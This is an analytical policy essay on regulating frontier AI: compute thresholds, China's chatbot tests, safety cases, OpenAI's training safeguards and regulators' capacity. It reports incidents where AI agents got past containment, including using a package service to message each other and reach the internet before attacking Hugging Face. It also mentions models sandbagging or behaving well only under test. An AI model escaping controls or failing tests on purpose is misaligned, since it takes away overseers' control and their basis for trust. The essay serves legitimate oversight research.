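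Outsiders can't reliably tell which models these are. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion parameters in use and 60 tokens for each, which gives the lower figure of 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations worked out above. Both figures are speculation, but an informed observer had put the models on the wrong side of the legal threshold and learned of the mistake only because the company volunteered the information.

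The problem gets worse as training methods become more efficient. Nesov also supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that newer methods could achieve the same with about a third as many. On those numbers, a rival could now match Fable 5 with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and after one more improvement in methods it could do so without coming under SB 53.

The European threshold is harder to avoid. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless it uses less than a tenth of California's figure for training compute. Even then, the Commission can designate it individually, a power California lacks.

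### Lowering the threshold, or replacing it

Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objects that this would raise costs for smaller companies and help the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs of leading models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that an Anthropic-written bill with the same threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

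The factor of 100 looks wrong for most of the year's Claude models. The worry about start-ups is sounder, since any fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But a legislature can protect start-ups by exempting companies below a set revenue, as SB 53 does for most of its duties. Cheaper computing and better algorithms will also make start-ups' models more capable, which is a reason to cover some start-ups eventually.

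Revenue alone would be a poor replacement. It is easy to check, and a company can't reduce it by training more efficiently. But it measures what a company sold last year, so the law wouldn't cover a well-funded laboratory that had a frontier model but no customers. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which stops a company with high revenue from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue, but it doesn't count money from investors who don't control the laboratory.

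A law could also define frontier models by what they can do. The difficulty is choosing the measure, as figures from Kaplan's article show. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies limit their own pace partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these values:

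| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A legal threshold at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Much of o3's ability came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. It could lower its capability index score only by weakening its product or lying. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the capability index had not sped up to match.

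The index is therefore the better measure, but it has drawbacks as a legal threshold. A developer learns the score only after training, but SB 53's drafters wanted it to know beforehand. The benchmarks behind the index will saturate and need replacing. General ability is also only loosely related to danger, so a specialised biology model could score badly and still be a serious threat. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. This proposal is meant for companies pacing themselves, and it would be much harder to write into a statute that a court has to apply.

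The remaining option is to regulate the company, regardless of which of its models is involved. A proposed California ballot measure would do this by creating a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as entities that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet thresholds of scale. Governor Newsom's recommendations of November 2026, at least as he announced them, are broader still and include baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow".

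Kaplan's disclosure supports the case for covering companies. Kaplan writes that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A frontier company would therefore find it hard to keep its total research computation small, even if each training run fell below 10<sup>26</sup>. A law could set its threshold on that total, but outsiders would find it harder to verify than a single run, and the law would still miss a small firm that downloads a capable open-weight model and removes the safeguards. The law would also need to scale its duties to each model's danger, or a company would have to file the same paperwork for its weakest model as for its strongest.

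### China's tests for chatbots

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its tests in February 2024 in *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* ("basic security requirements for generative AI services"). A later version became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the national standard is formally only recommended but supports the filing process for chatbots with influence over public opinion, and that the 2024 document set the criteria for the security assessment that China's rules on generative AI require.

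The table draws on the summary of the national standard by Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, and on TC260's document of 2024.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
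| Questions the service should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

AGORA's English text of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* defines "acceptable" training data as data free of 31 listed risks. The last row guards against a chatbot that refuses everything, which would otherwise pass the refusal test with a perfect score.

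The tests are statistically decent. If the questions are a fair sample, a service that gives acceptable answers to 92% of all such questions will get at least 900 out of 1,000 right, and so pass, about 99% of the time. A service whose true rate is 88% will pass only about 3% of the time. Samples this large can separate the two quite reliably, whereas the trial with 153 novices could not draw such a clear distinction for biology.

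But the tolerances would be far too loose for catastrophic risk. A service may answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. Fifteen offensive answers would do limited harm, but even one answer with working instructions for a nerve agent would be unacceptable.

The standard is largely about content. It mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in the draft generally matched those in China's 2019 rules on online content. The 2024 text also defines its subject as services offered to the public in China, which excludes models that a company uses only internally. Tests like these therefore wouldn't have caught the OpenAI agents that broke out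 of a test environment in July 2026.

This limits what other countries can learn from China. Its officials could fix a pass mark because the state decides which content is forbidden, and someone can read an answer and check it against the list. But nobody can tell from reading an answer whether it would get a novice through eight weeks of laboratory work. China has shown that a government can write a precise test for speech it already regulates, but not that a government can write one for weapons or loss of control.

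It is also unclear whether the tests changed how the services behave. If a chatbot refuses a political question, the company may be obeying the older content rules, so the refusal isn't evidence that the standard worked. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. Each provider assembles its own question banks, so it could game the tests by choosing easy questions. Inspectors could check for this by asking questions of their own. If a service scored 97% on its own bank and 80% on the inspectors' questions, the provider would have either tuned it to the test or chosen easy questions. Publishing these results would provide much better evidence than is available now.

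### How long an update takes

All these numbers will need revising, and the pace of model releases gives a rough idea of how quickly. 机器之心 lists leading Claude models from April, June, August and September 2026, or about one every two months.

| Way of updating | Example | Time | Releases in that time, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review followed by legislation | SB 53's threshold | 15 months to the first recommendations, and about 27 to a change in the law | 7 to 13 |
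| Technical standard | China's tests, from TC260's document to the national standard | 14 months to adoption, 20 to taking effect | 7 to 10 |
| Agency scheme | California's register of AI auditors | At least two years to full operation | 12 or more |
| Delegated act | The EU's threshold | Three to six months for objections, after drafting | 1 to 3, plus drafting |

California's review is the slowest way to change a single number. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department accepted public comments only until June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but the statute requires it to assess recent evidence and it could still consider the disclosure. The legislature would then have to adopt any update, as Regulatory Oversight points out. If legislators acted on the first report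 as quickly as they did with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect the following January, the new threshold would apply from January 2028.

The bill originally let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Removing it protected companies from the risk that an official would widen the law without a vote. It also means the state can't respond quickly now that the law's threshold turns out to miss frontier models.

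Agencies aren't always quick either. *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (de Boer) reports that the state's new register of AI auditors need not be in full operation until January 2029. But setting up a register takes longer than changing a number, so an agency could probably revise a threshold faster than that. Governments can also move very fast when they skip consultation. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A deadline that short is feasible for hiring an auditor, but it leaves little time to discover that a new test is flawed.

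The EU's delegated acts are a compromise between these approaches. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The full process takes longer because the Commission first needs time to gather evidence and consult experts. Elected bodies keep a veto but don't have to pass a new law for each change. California's legislature could copy this arrangement if it wanted to restore some of the attorney general's lost flexibility.

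A law can also refer to a technical standard and let a committee update it. China's experience suggests that this isn't especially fast, even when the committee is revising an existing text. TC260 issued its document in February 2024 and had a draft national standard by May, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It adopted the final version in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* dates it from November.

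It also matters whether a law's reference to a standard is dated. Under the Chinese standard's rules for citing other standards, a dated reference means that edition only, while an undated one means the latest edition with all its amendments. If a law uses a dated reference and the committee later improves its test, the old test stays compulsory until the legislature updates the reference. An undated reference avoids this but gives a lot of power to change the law to a committee that may include the regulated companies.

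An expiry date, by contrast, removes the old rule without supplying a new one. SB 53 has no expiry date for its threshold. A two-year limit would have required legislators to reconsider the number in 2027, even if nobody was pressing them to. The danger is that they fail to agree and the law lapses entirely. A legislature could reduce that danger by having only the prescribed test expire and requiring developers from then on to justify a test of their own. Companies that disliked the prescribed test would have a reason to block its renewal, but they would still have to test.

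China's standard fixes the categories that a service's list of forbidden keywords must cover, but keeps the list current by requiring the provider to update it every week. The required sizes of the lists and question banks have been much more stable. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* found that the final 2024 document kept the draft's figures. For hacking tests, where testers can write new tasks fairly cheaply, a law could similarly fix how many attempts a developer must make and what it must report, while a government institute replaces the tasks before each release.

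## Can a safety case show that a broad duty has been met?

Instead of repeatedly updating a number in the law, a legislature could require each developer to argue that its own model is safe. The argument could then change with the models while the law stayed the same. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to demand such an argument, called a safety case, before each new deployment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

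A safety case begins with one claim about a system in a stated use, such as "releasing this model on our own servers poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can check such a broad claim directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two methods for this. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a hard-to-test claim with a similar one that is easier to test, so that "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of exercises".

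Each of these moves depends on a further claim, either that the parts cover everything or that the exercises resemble the real task, and the developer has to defend that claim too. The developer also lists the defeaters, which are the reasons the argument might be wrong, and explains how it has dealt with each. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why a test score is evidence of safety.

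### An argument that a model can't help a novice hacker

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious cyber harm, even without safeguards. One of their examples is a person with no technical training who wants to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a water company. The table simplifies their argument to six steps.

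| Step | What the developer claims | Evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Steps 2 to 6 | The developer has overlooked a kind of attack |
| 2 | It can deal with new kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen | Monitoring after release, and a procedure for taking the model offline | Harm may come too fast, or the company may be reluctant to withdraw its product |
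| 3 | For known kinds of attack, the model doesn't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Research on who attacks what, and how | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| 4 | Two sets of hacking exercises are a fair substitute for a real attack | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert opinion | The developer may have chosen exercises that its model fails |
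| 5 | Non-experts using the model score lower than apprentices | Test results and an independent review | The testers may have made mistakes |
| 6 | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers may have better training data, or the model may fail on purpose |

In the exercises, the person or model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Suppose, using invented figures, that non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of them, non-experts with the model solve 25%, and apprentices solve 40%. The model helps non-experts, but not enough to match apprentices, so the claim in step 5 holds. If better prompts would have added 10 points, non-experts with the model would solve 35%, which is still below the apprentices' 40%. But if the apprentices in the experiment were also unusually good, and ordinary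 ones would solve only 30%, non-experts with the model would do better than ordinary apprentices and the claim would fail.

More testing can reduce both of those doubts, but it does much less to support step 4, the weakest step in the argument. Someone who fails the exercises might still break into a water company that never changed its default passwords, and someone who solves them might struggle in a real network. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack real infrastructure, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Goemans and colleagues concede that the lack of reliable data on how much models help people makes such an argument less credible. If the exercises are a poor substitute for real attacks, the developer will have shown very little about those attacks, even if steps 5 and 6 are flawless.

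Goemans and colleagues think the core challenge may be completeness, because a developer can't be sure it has identified every relevant danger. That is a serious problem for steps 1 and 3, but a weak step 4 undermines the argument even for the danger the developer did identify. Feakins and colleagues object to step 2 as well, because the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about new kinds of attack without explaining why that evidence is enough.

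### When the model is able to do harm

A developer can argue that its model is unable to help a novice only while models are weak. In September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with suitable tools, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing the details. No developer could honestly claim that such a model can't help a novice.

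Clymer and co-authors (2024) described four kinds of argument, which become necessary as models become more capable.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the harm, even without safeguards | The tests may have missed an ability |
| Control | The model could do the harm, but the safeguards prevent it | An attacker or the model may get round the safeguards |
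| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm, but it reliably behaves well | It may behave well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | AI advisers with a record of good judgement consider the system safe | The advisers may share the system's faults |

Early work concentrated on inability, the simplest of these to argue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that splits the main claim into one claim for each dangerous ability and gives evidence that the model lacks it. The paper warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound, even for near-future models.

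Critics can therefore object that an inability argument expires, because the next model may have the missing ability or someone may find a tool that brings it out in the current one. Defenders can reply that an argument should expire when its premises stop being true. The developer has stated what would defeat its claim, so other people know what to watch for, whereas a test certificate can stay on file long after its results have stopped applying. This reply holds as long as somebody has to act when the argument fails. In the template, the developer has to act, but it would lose money by taking its model offline and couldn't recall a model whose weights it had published.

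When a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of causing serious harm, the arguments it must use instead are also harder to prove. Containment is one of the main safeguards in research, and OpenAI had trouble with it twice in less than three months. In the July escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, its controls were supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and one another. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents got past both barriers by using a single internal service that supplied software packages to leave one another messages and reach the internet. On 20 September, another agent exploited a badly configured part of the training network to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

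### What developers do now, and what outsiders can see

Eight days after the second incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

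OpenAI's guidelines describe a fairly demanding internal process, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent, to which the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the case. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

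In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach from training to release. A model moves from research to everyday use by staff, and then to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that it has to pass a safety review before each move, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

The argument for safety has to change at these gates. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model at work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and classifiers that block misuse. The first gate deserves the closest review, because the company starts to depend on the model's good behaviour just as the model gets access to the company's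 systems.

OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or an automatic system. This is precise evidence for one claim in a control argument, and a large improvement on two and a half hours. But the figure excludes the time before the order, so a complete argument would also need evidence about how quickly the monitors notice a problem and how often they miss one.

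Other developers have made similar promises. Anthropic's 2025 policy included an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Google DeepMind also includes safety cases in its framework, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches, including the cyber template and one for a control argument. These are useful to developers, but a template contains no results, so it can't show that a particular model is safe.

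| Part of OpenAI's process | Who can see or test it |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for safety cases | The public |
| Results of evaluations before release | The public, in a report called a system card |
| Findings about serious incidents | The public, after the investigation |
| The safety case for a training run | Senior leaders, a board committee and auditors |
| The most capable models before release | Outside testers |

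Outsiders can therefore read OpenAI's conclusions and many of its test results, but they can't necessarily follow the argument that connects them. In the water company example, the public might see the score of 25% but not the reasons for thinking the exercises resemble an attack. In November OpenAI began to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine some of its work from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

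Practice across the industry is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it uses a broader set of evaluations and works with various outside testers. The index gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last, even though it had signed the European code.

### What a legal mandate would add

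California, New York, Illinois, the EU and China don't yet require developers to get a safety case accepted before they train or release a model. The EU comes closest with the Model Report, but the code that calls for it is voluntary, and a developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report.

OpenAI's safety cases for training are also voluntary. SB 53 binds the company to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally. OpenAI could therefore probably abandon its training guidelines without breaking that framework, though SB 53 would still forbid it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

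A mandate could put the burden of proof on the developer. In the hacking example, nobody can prove whether the exercises are a fair substitute for a real attack. Under a duty of care, the state has to show that the developer was careless, so it would probably lose. If the developer had to prove its case first, the same uncertainty would force it to find better evidence or restrict the model. This protects the public better when the science is immature, but it could also keep a harmless model off the market because nobody knows how to prove that it is harmless.

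The law would also need to give someone outside the company the power to reject a safety case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. A veto by the chief scientist is a real check on a training team, but the chief scientist still works for a company that loses money when a release is late. An outside reviewer would need the expertise to find a weak step in the case and the authority to delay the release until the developer fixes it.

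Finally, the reviewer needs a criterion for accepting a case. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and the company decides what is sufficient. British safety law requires firms to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing each risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

This is stricter than the Hand formula, which requires only precautions that cost less than the loss they prevent. In the earlier example, the formula required the $30 million monitoring system only if the yearly probability of an epidemic was above about 1 in 1,700. If a regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it was more than ten times the benefit (an invented figure), the developer would have to install the system at any probability above about 1 in 17,000. The probability is no easier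 to estimate under the stricter test, but the developer would have to be much surer that the danger was small before skipping the precaution.

A mandate could still drift towards prescribed practices. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal by Clymer and co-authors to turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to let firms fit the argument to the system. A regulator could reduce this tension by publishing arguments it had accepted and letting developers use different ones. This would give small developers examples to follow while still allowing leading developers to use better methods.

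A safety case is better evidence of careful conduct than of a safe result. A developer that investigated every doubt it could find but was still wrong about the risk would have a good defence under a duty of care. Its safety case would prove much less if the law instead required the risk to stay below a fixed level.

### Bias, paperwork and false precision

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence, and choose dangerous-capability tests that the model is likely to fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter way to build safety cases, accepts that this is a natural concern. Good outside reviewers help, but they tend to get involved late. The paper's method therefore makes the search for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) a documented part of the work from the start, and allows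 for a "countercase" that argues that the system is unsafe.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to AI. It compares the developer to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. It cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of any strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is only one case, but it supports having a challenger from outside the company. OpenAI's dissent is a weaker version because the challenger works for the company.

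Another criticism is that safety cases produce paperwork instead of safety. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and think that frontier AI developers could fall into it. They report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October 2026 that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough". He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson is only one witness, but he was unusually well placed, and he made this criticism even though the launches he worked on had safety reports.

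Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case starts during design. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer could similarly limit a model's knowledge of weapons during training, instead of looking for it afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this standard because they apply before and during training. A reviewer would have reason to suspect paper safety if the case never led the company to delay a run, change the training data or replace a poor test.

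The problem is worse when a safety case is long. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) warns that safety case arguments can grow too complex for third parties to analyse, and a company could hide a weak step among hundreds of strong ones.

It is also hard to know how much confidence a case deserves. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because

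0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95.

A full safety case would contain many more components. With 50 components, each 99% certain, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 61%, and nobody can honestly claim 99% confidence in a statement such as "these exercises are a fair substitute for a real attack". The 61% is confidence that the argument is right, so the other 39% isn't the probability of a disaster.

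The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that one failure defeats the argument. A developer can do better with separate arguments for the same conclusion. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each is 90% certain, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But independence is hard to establish. In July, one software service defeated both the barrier that separated OpenAI's agents from each other and the barrier that separated them from the internet. Before that, a developer might have counted those barriers as two safeguards.

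Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to quantify confidence but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. Goemans and colleagues prefer a limit in words, because a number would suggest a rigour that doesn't exist yet. If a law demanded 95% confidence, developers would probably state 95% in every safety case. It would be more useful to require the developer to name the weakest step and explain what evidence would strengthen it. In the hacking example, the reviewer could then reject the case until the developer had tested whether success at the exercises predicts success in a realistic copy of a water company's network.

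## Who knows enough to judge what developers do?

To reject a safety case, a reviewer has to know enough about the model and the company to find the weak step in its argument. The developer controls nearly all of that information.

| What the developer knows | Why it matters | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| How capable its unreleased models are | They may be well ahead of anything public | Nothing before an announcement or an escape |
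| How it uses models internally | Agents may reach sensitive systems with little supervision | General statements in published plans |
| How it trains its models | The computation used decides which laws apply | Estimates, such as the one that put some Claude models on the wrong side of California's threshold |
| Which tests went badly | A developer can repeat a test until its model passes | The results it chooses to publish |
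| How often something nearly went wrong | Near misses are the best available substitute for disasters as evidence | Incidents that the developer discloses or a victim notices |

Selective reporting can mislead outsiders even if every published result is true. Suppose a dangerous model passes a safety test half the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the model has a 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%, chance of passing at least once, and the developer can publish only a passing result. An official who saw all five results would typically find two or three failures.

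The developer's own knowledge also has gaps. According to the California attorney general, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. An official with the right to see every company document wouldn't have discovered the attack sooner.

### Why both rules and duties suffer

To write a good rule about containing AI agents, officials need to know which containment methods work. A government can learn much of this by hiring researchers and running its own experiments. Officials enforcing a broad duty, however, need to know what a particular company did, such as how it set up its network, what its staff warned about and how its managers responded. Even an expert can't work that out from outside the company.

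Officials who don't understand containment may write a rule that makes every developer install the wrong safeguard. Under a broad duty, careless developers will often escape liability because officials who can't see what happens inside a company will struggle to prove that it was careless.

This qualifies Schuett and colleagues' assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A regulator may be able to judge a practice without knowing enough to prescribe it, but only if it can see what the company does. Without that access, judging may be harder than writing rules, because a regulator can at least draw on published research to write a rule.

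### What the public bodies have to work with

Four public bodies are the most likely to do the judging, and their resources and powers differ greatly.

| Body | Resources | Role |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, about half of them in its two enforcement units | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | About $11 million a year | Tests models and works on standards, but isn't a regulator |
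| UK AI Security Institute | A government research team that tests leading models | Relies largely on companies' cooperation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A general emergency agency that took on AI reports under SB 53 | Receives reports and summaries, with no duty to inspect |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can start by requiring a developer to hand over documents. If these are insufficient, or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code.

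The AI Office has few people for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament that the office's AI safety unit had over 40 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) put the figure at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's chairs expected its safety chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies, so 36 people would mean roughly two to seven for each. Much of the rest of the office works on other subjects, and the European Commission lists units for robotics, health and innovation policy.

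The office is growing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter to EU leaders, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Filling the posts may be harder than funding them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. The Commission has since appointed Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as adviser and assembled a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. The panel could be especially useful for biology, since Virkkunen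 described the staff's technical expertise as mainly in cybersecurity.

The American body, CAISI, is much too small for its task. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at $11 million and shows a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives Congress's allocation as $10 million, about half of one percent of NIST's total, while the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, which is several times its present budget on any of these estimates.

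CAISI's purpose may be a bigger obstacle than its budget. In March, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, and the security of American systems. According to NIST's website, CAISI should also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A body with these aims can still test models honestly, but its staff might hesitate to announce that a leading American model is dangerous.

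The British institute has a strong research record despite its weak formal position. Its researchers have shown how much a model's score can depend on the testing budget, and other governments can use that finding. But research alone doesn't give officials a right to inspect a company that stops cooperating. California's emergency office depends on what developers tell it, though it has begun to acquire some expertise, since someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* now works there.

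### Reports and whistleblowers

Mandatory reporting is the remedy that requires the least work from officials, because the developer gathers the information. The EU's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic show why it may need to be mandatory. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, so it isn't clear yet whether compelling the companies produced better answers.

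Christoph offers a more encouraging precedent from the EU's law on large online platforms. Within months of the main duties taking effect, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against companies including TikTok and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms began to take compliance more seriously once officials were asking specific questions. AI developers may respond the same way, although the platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition law.

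A report is weak evidence because the company writes it, often after it knows it is in trouble. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. If a developer had to log every agent's actions as they happened, an investigator could later compare the report with the log. A developer could still misjudge an incident as too minor to report, so officials would also need to inspect a sample of the logs when nothing seemed wrong.

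Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps in these reports. An employee may know that a manager ignored a failed test, or that no one reported a near miss to the regulator. According to Politis, the AI Office now has separate channels for people who work with AI developers, for companies that build on their models, and for complaints from the public. These channels cost little, and officials could learn from one specific tip which documents to request, but the channels are too new to have much of a record.

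But a whistleblower has to know about the problem, recognise that it is serious and be willing to risk their career. California's narrow protection makes that risk harder to accept for engineers outside safety teams. Officials also cannot infer much from silence, because it could mean that a company is careful or that its staff are afraid.

### Government tests before release

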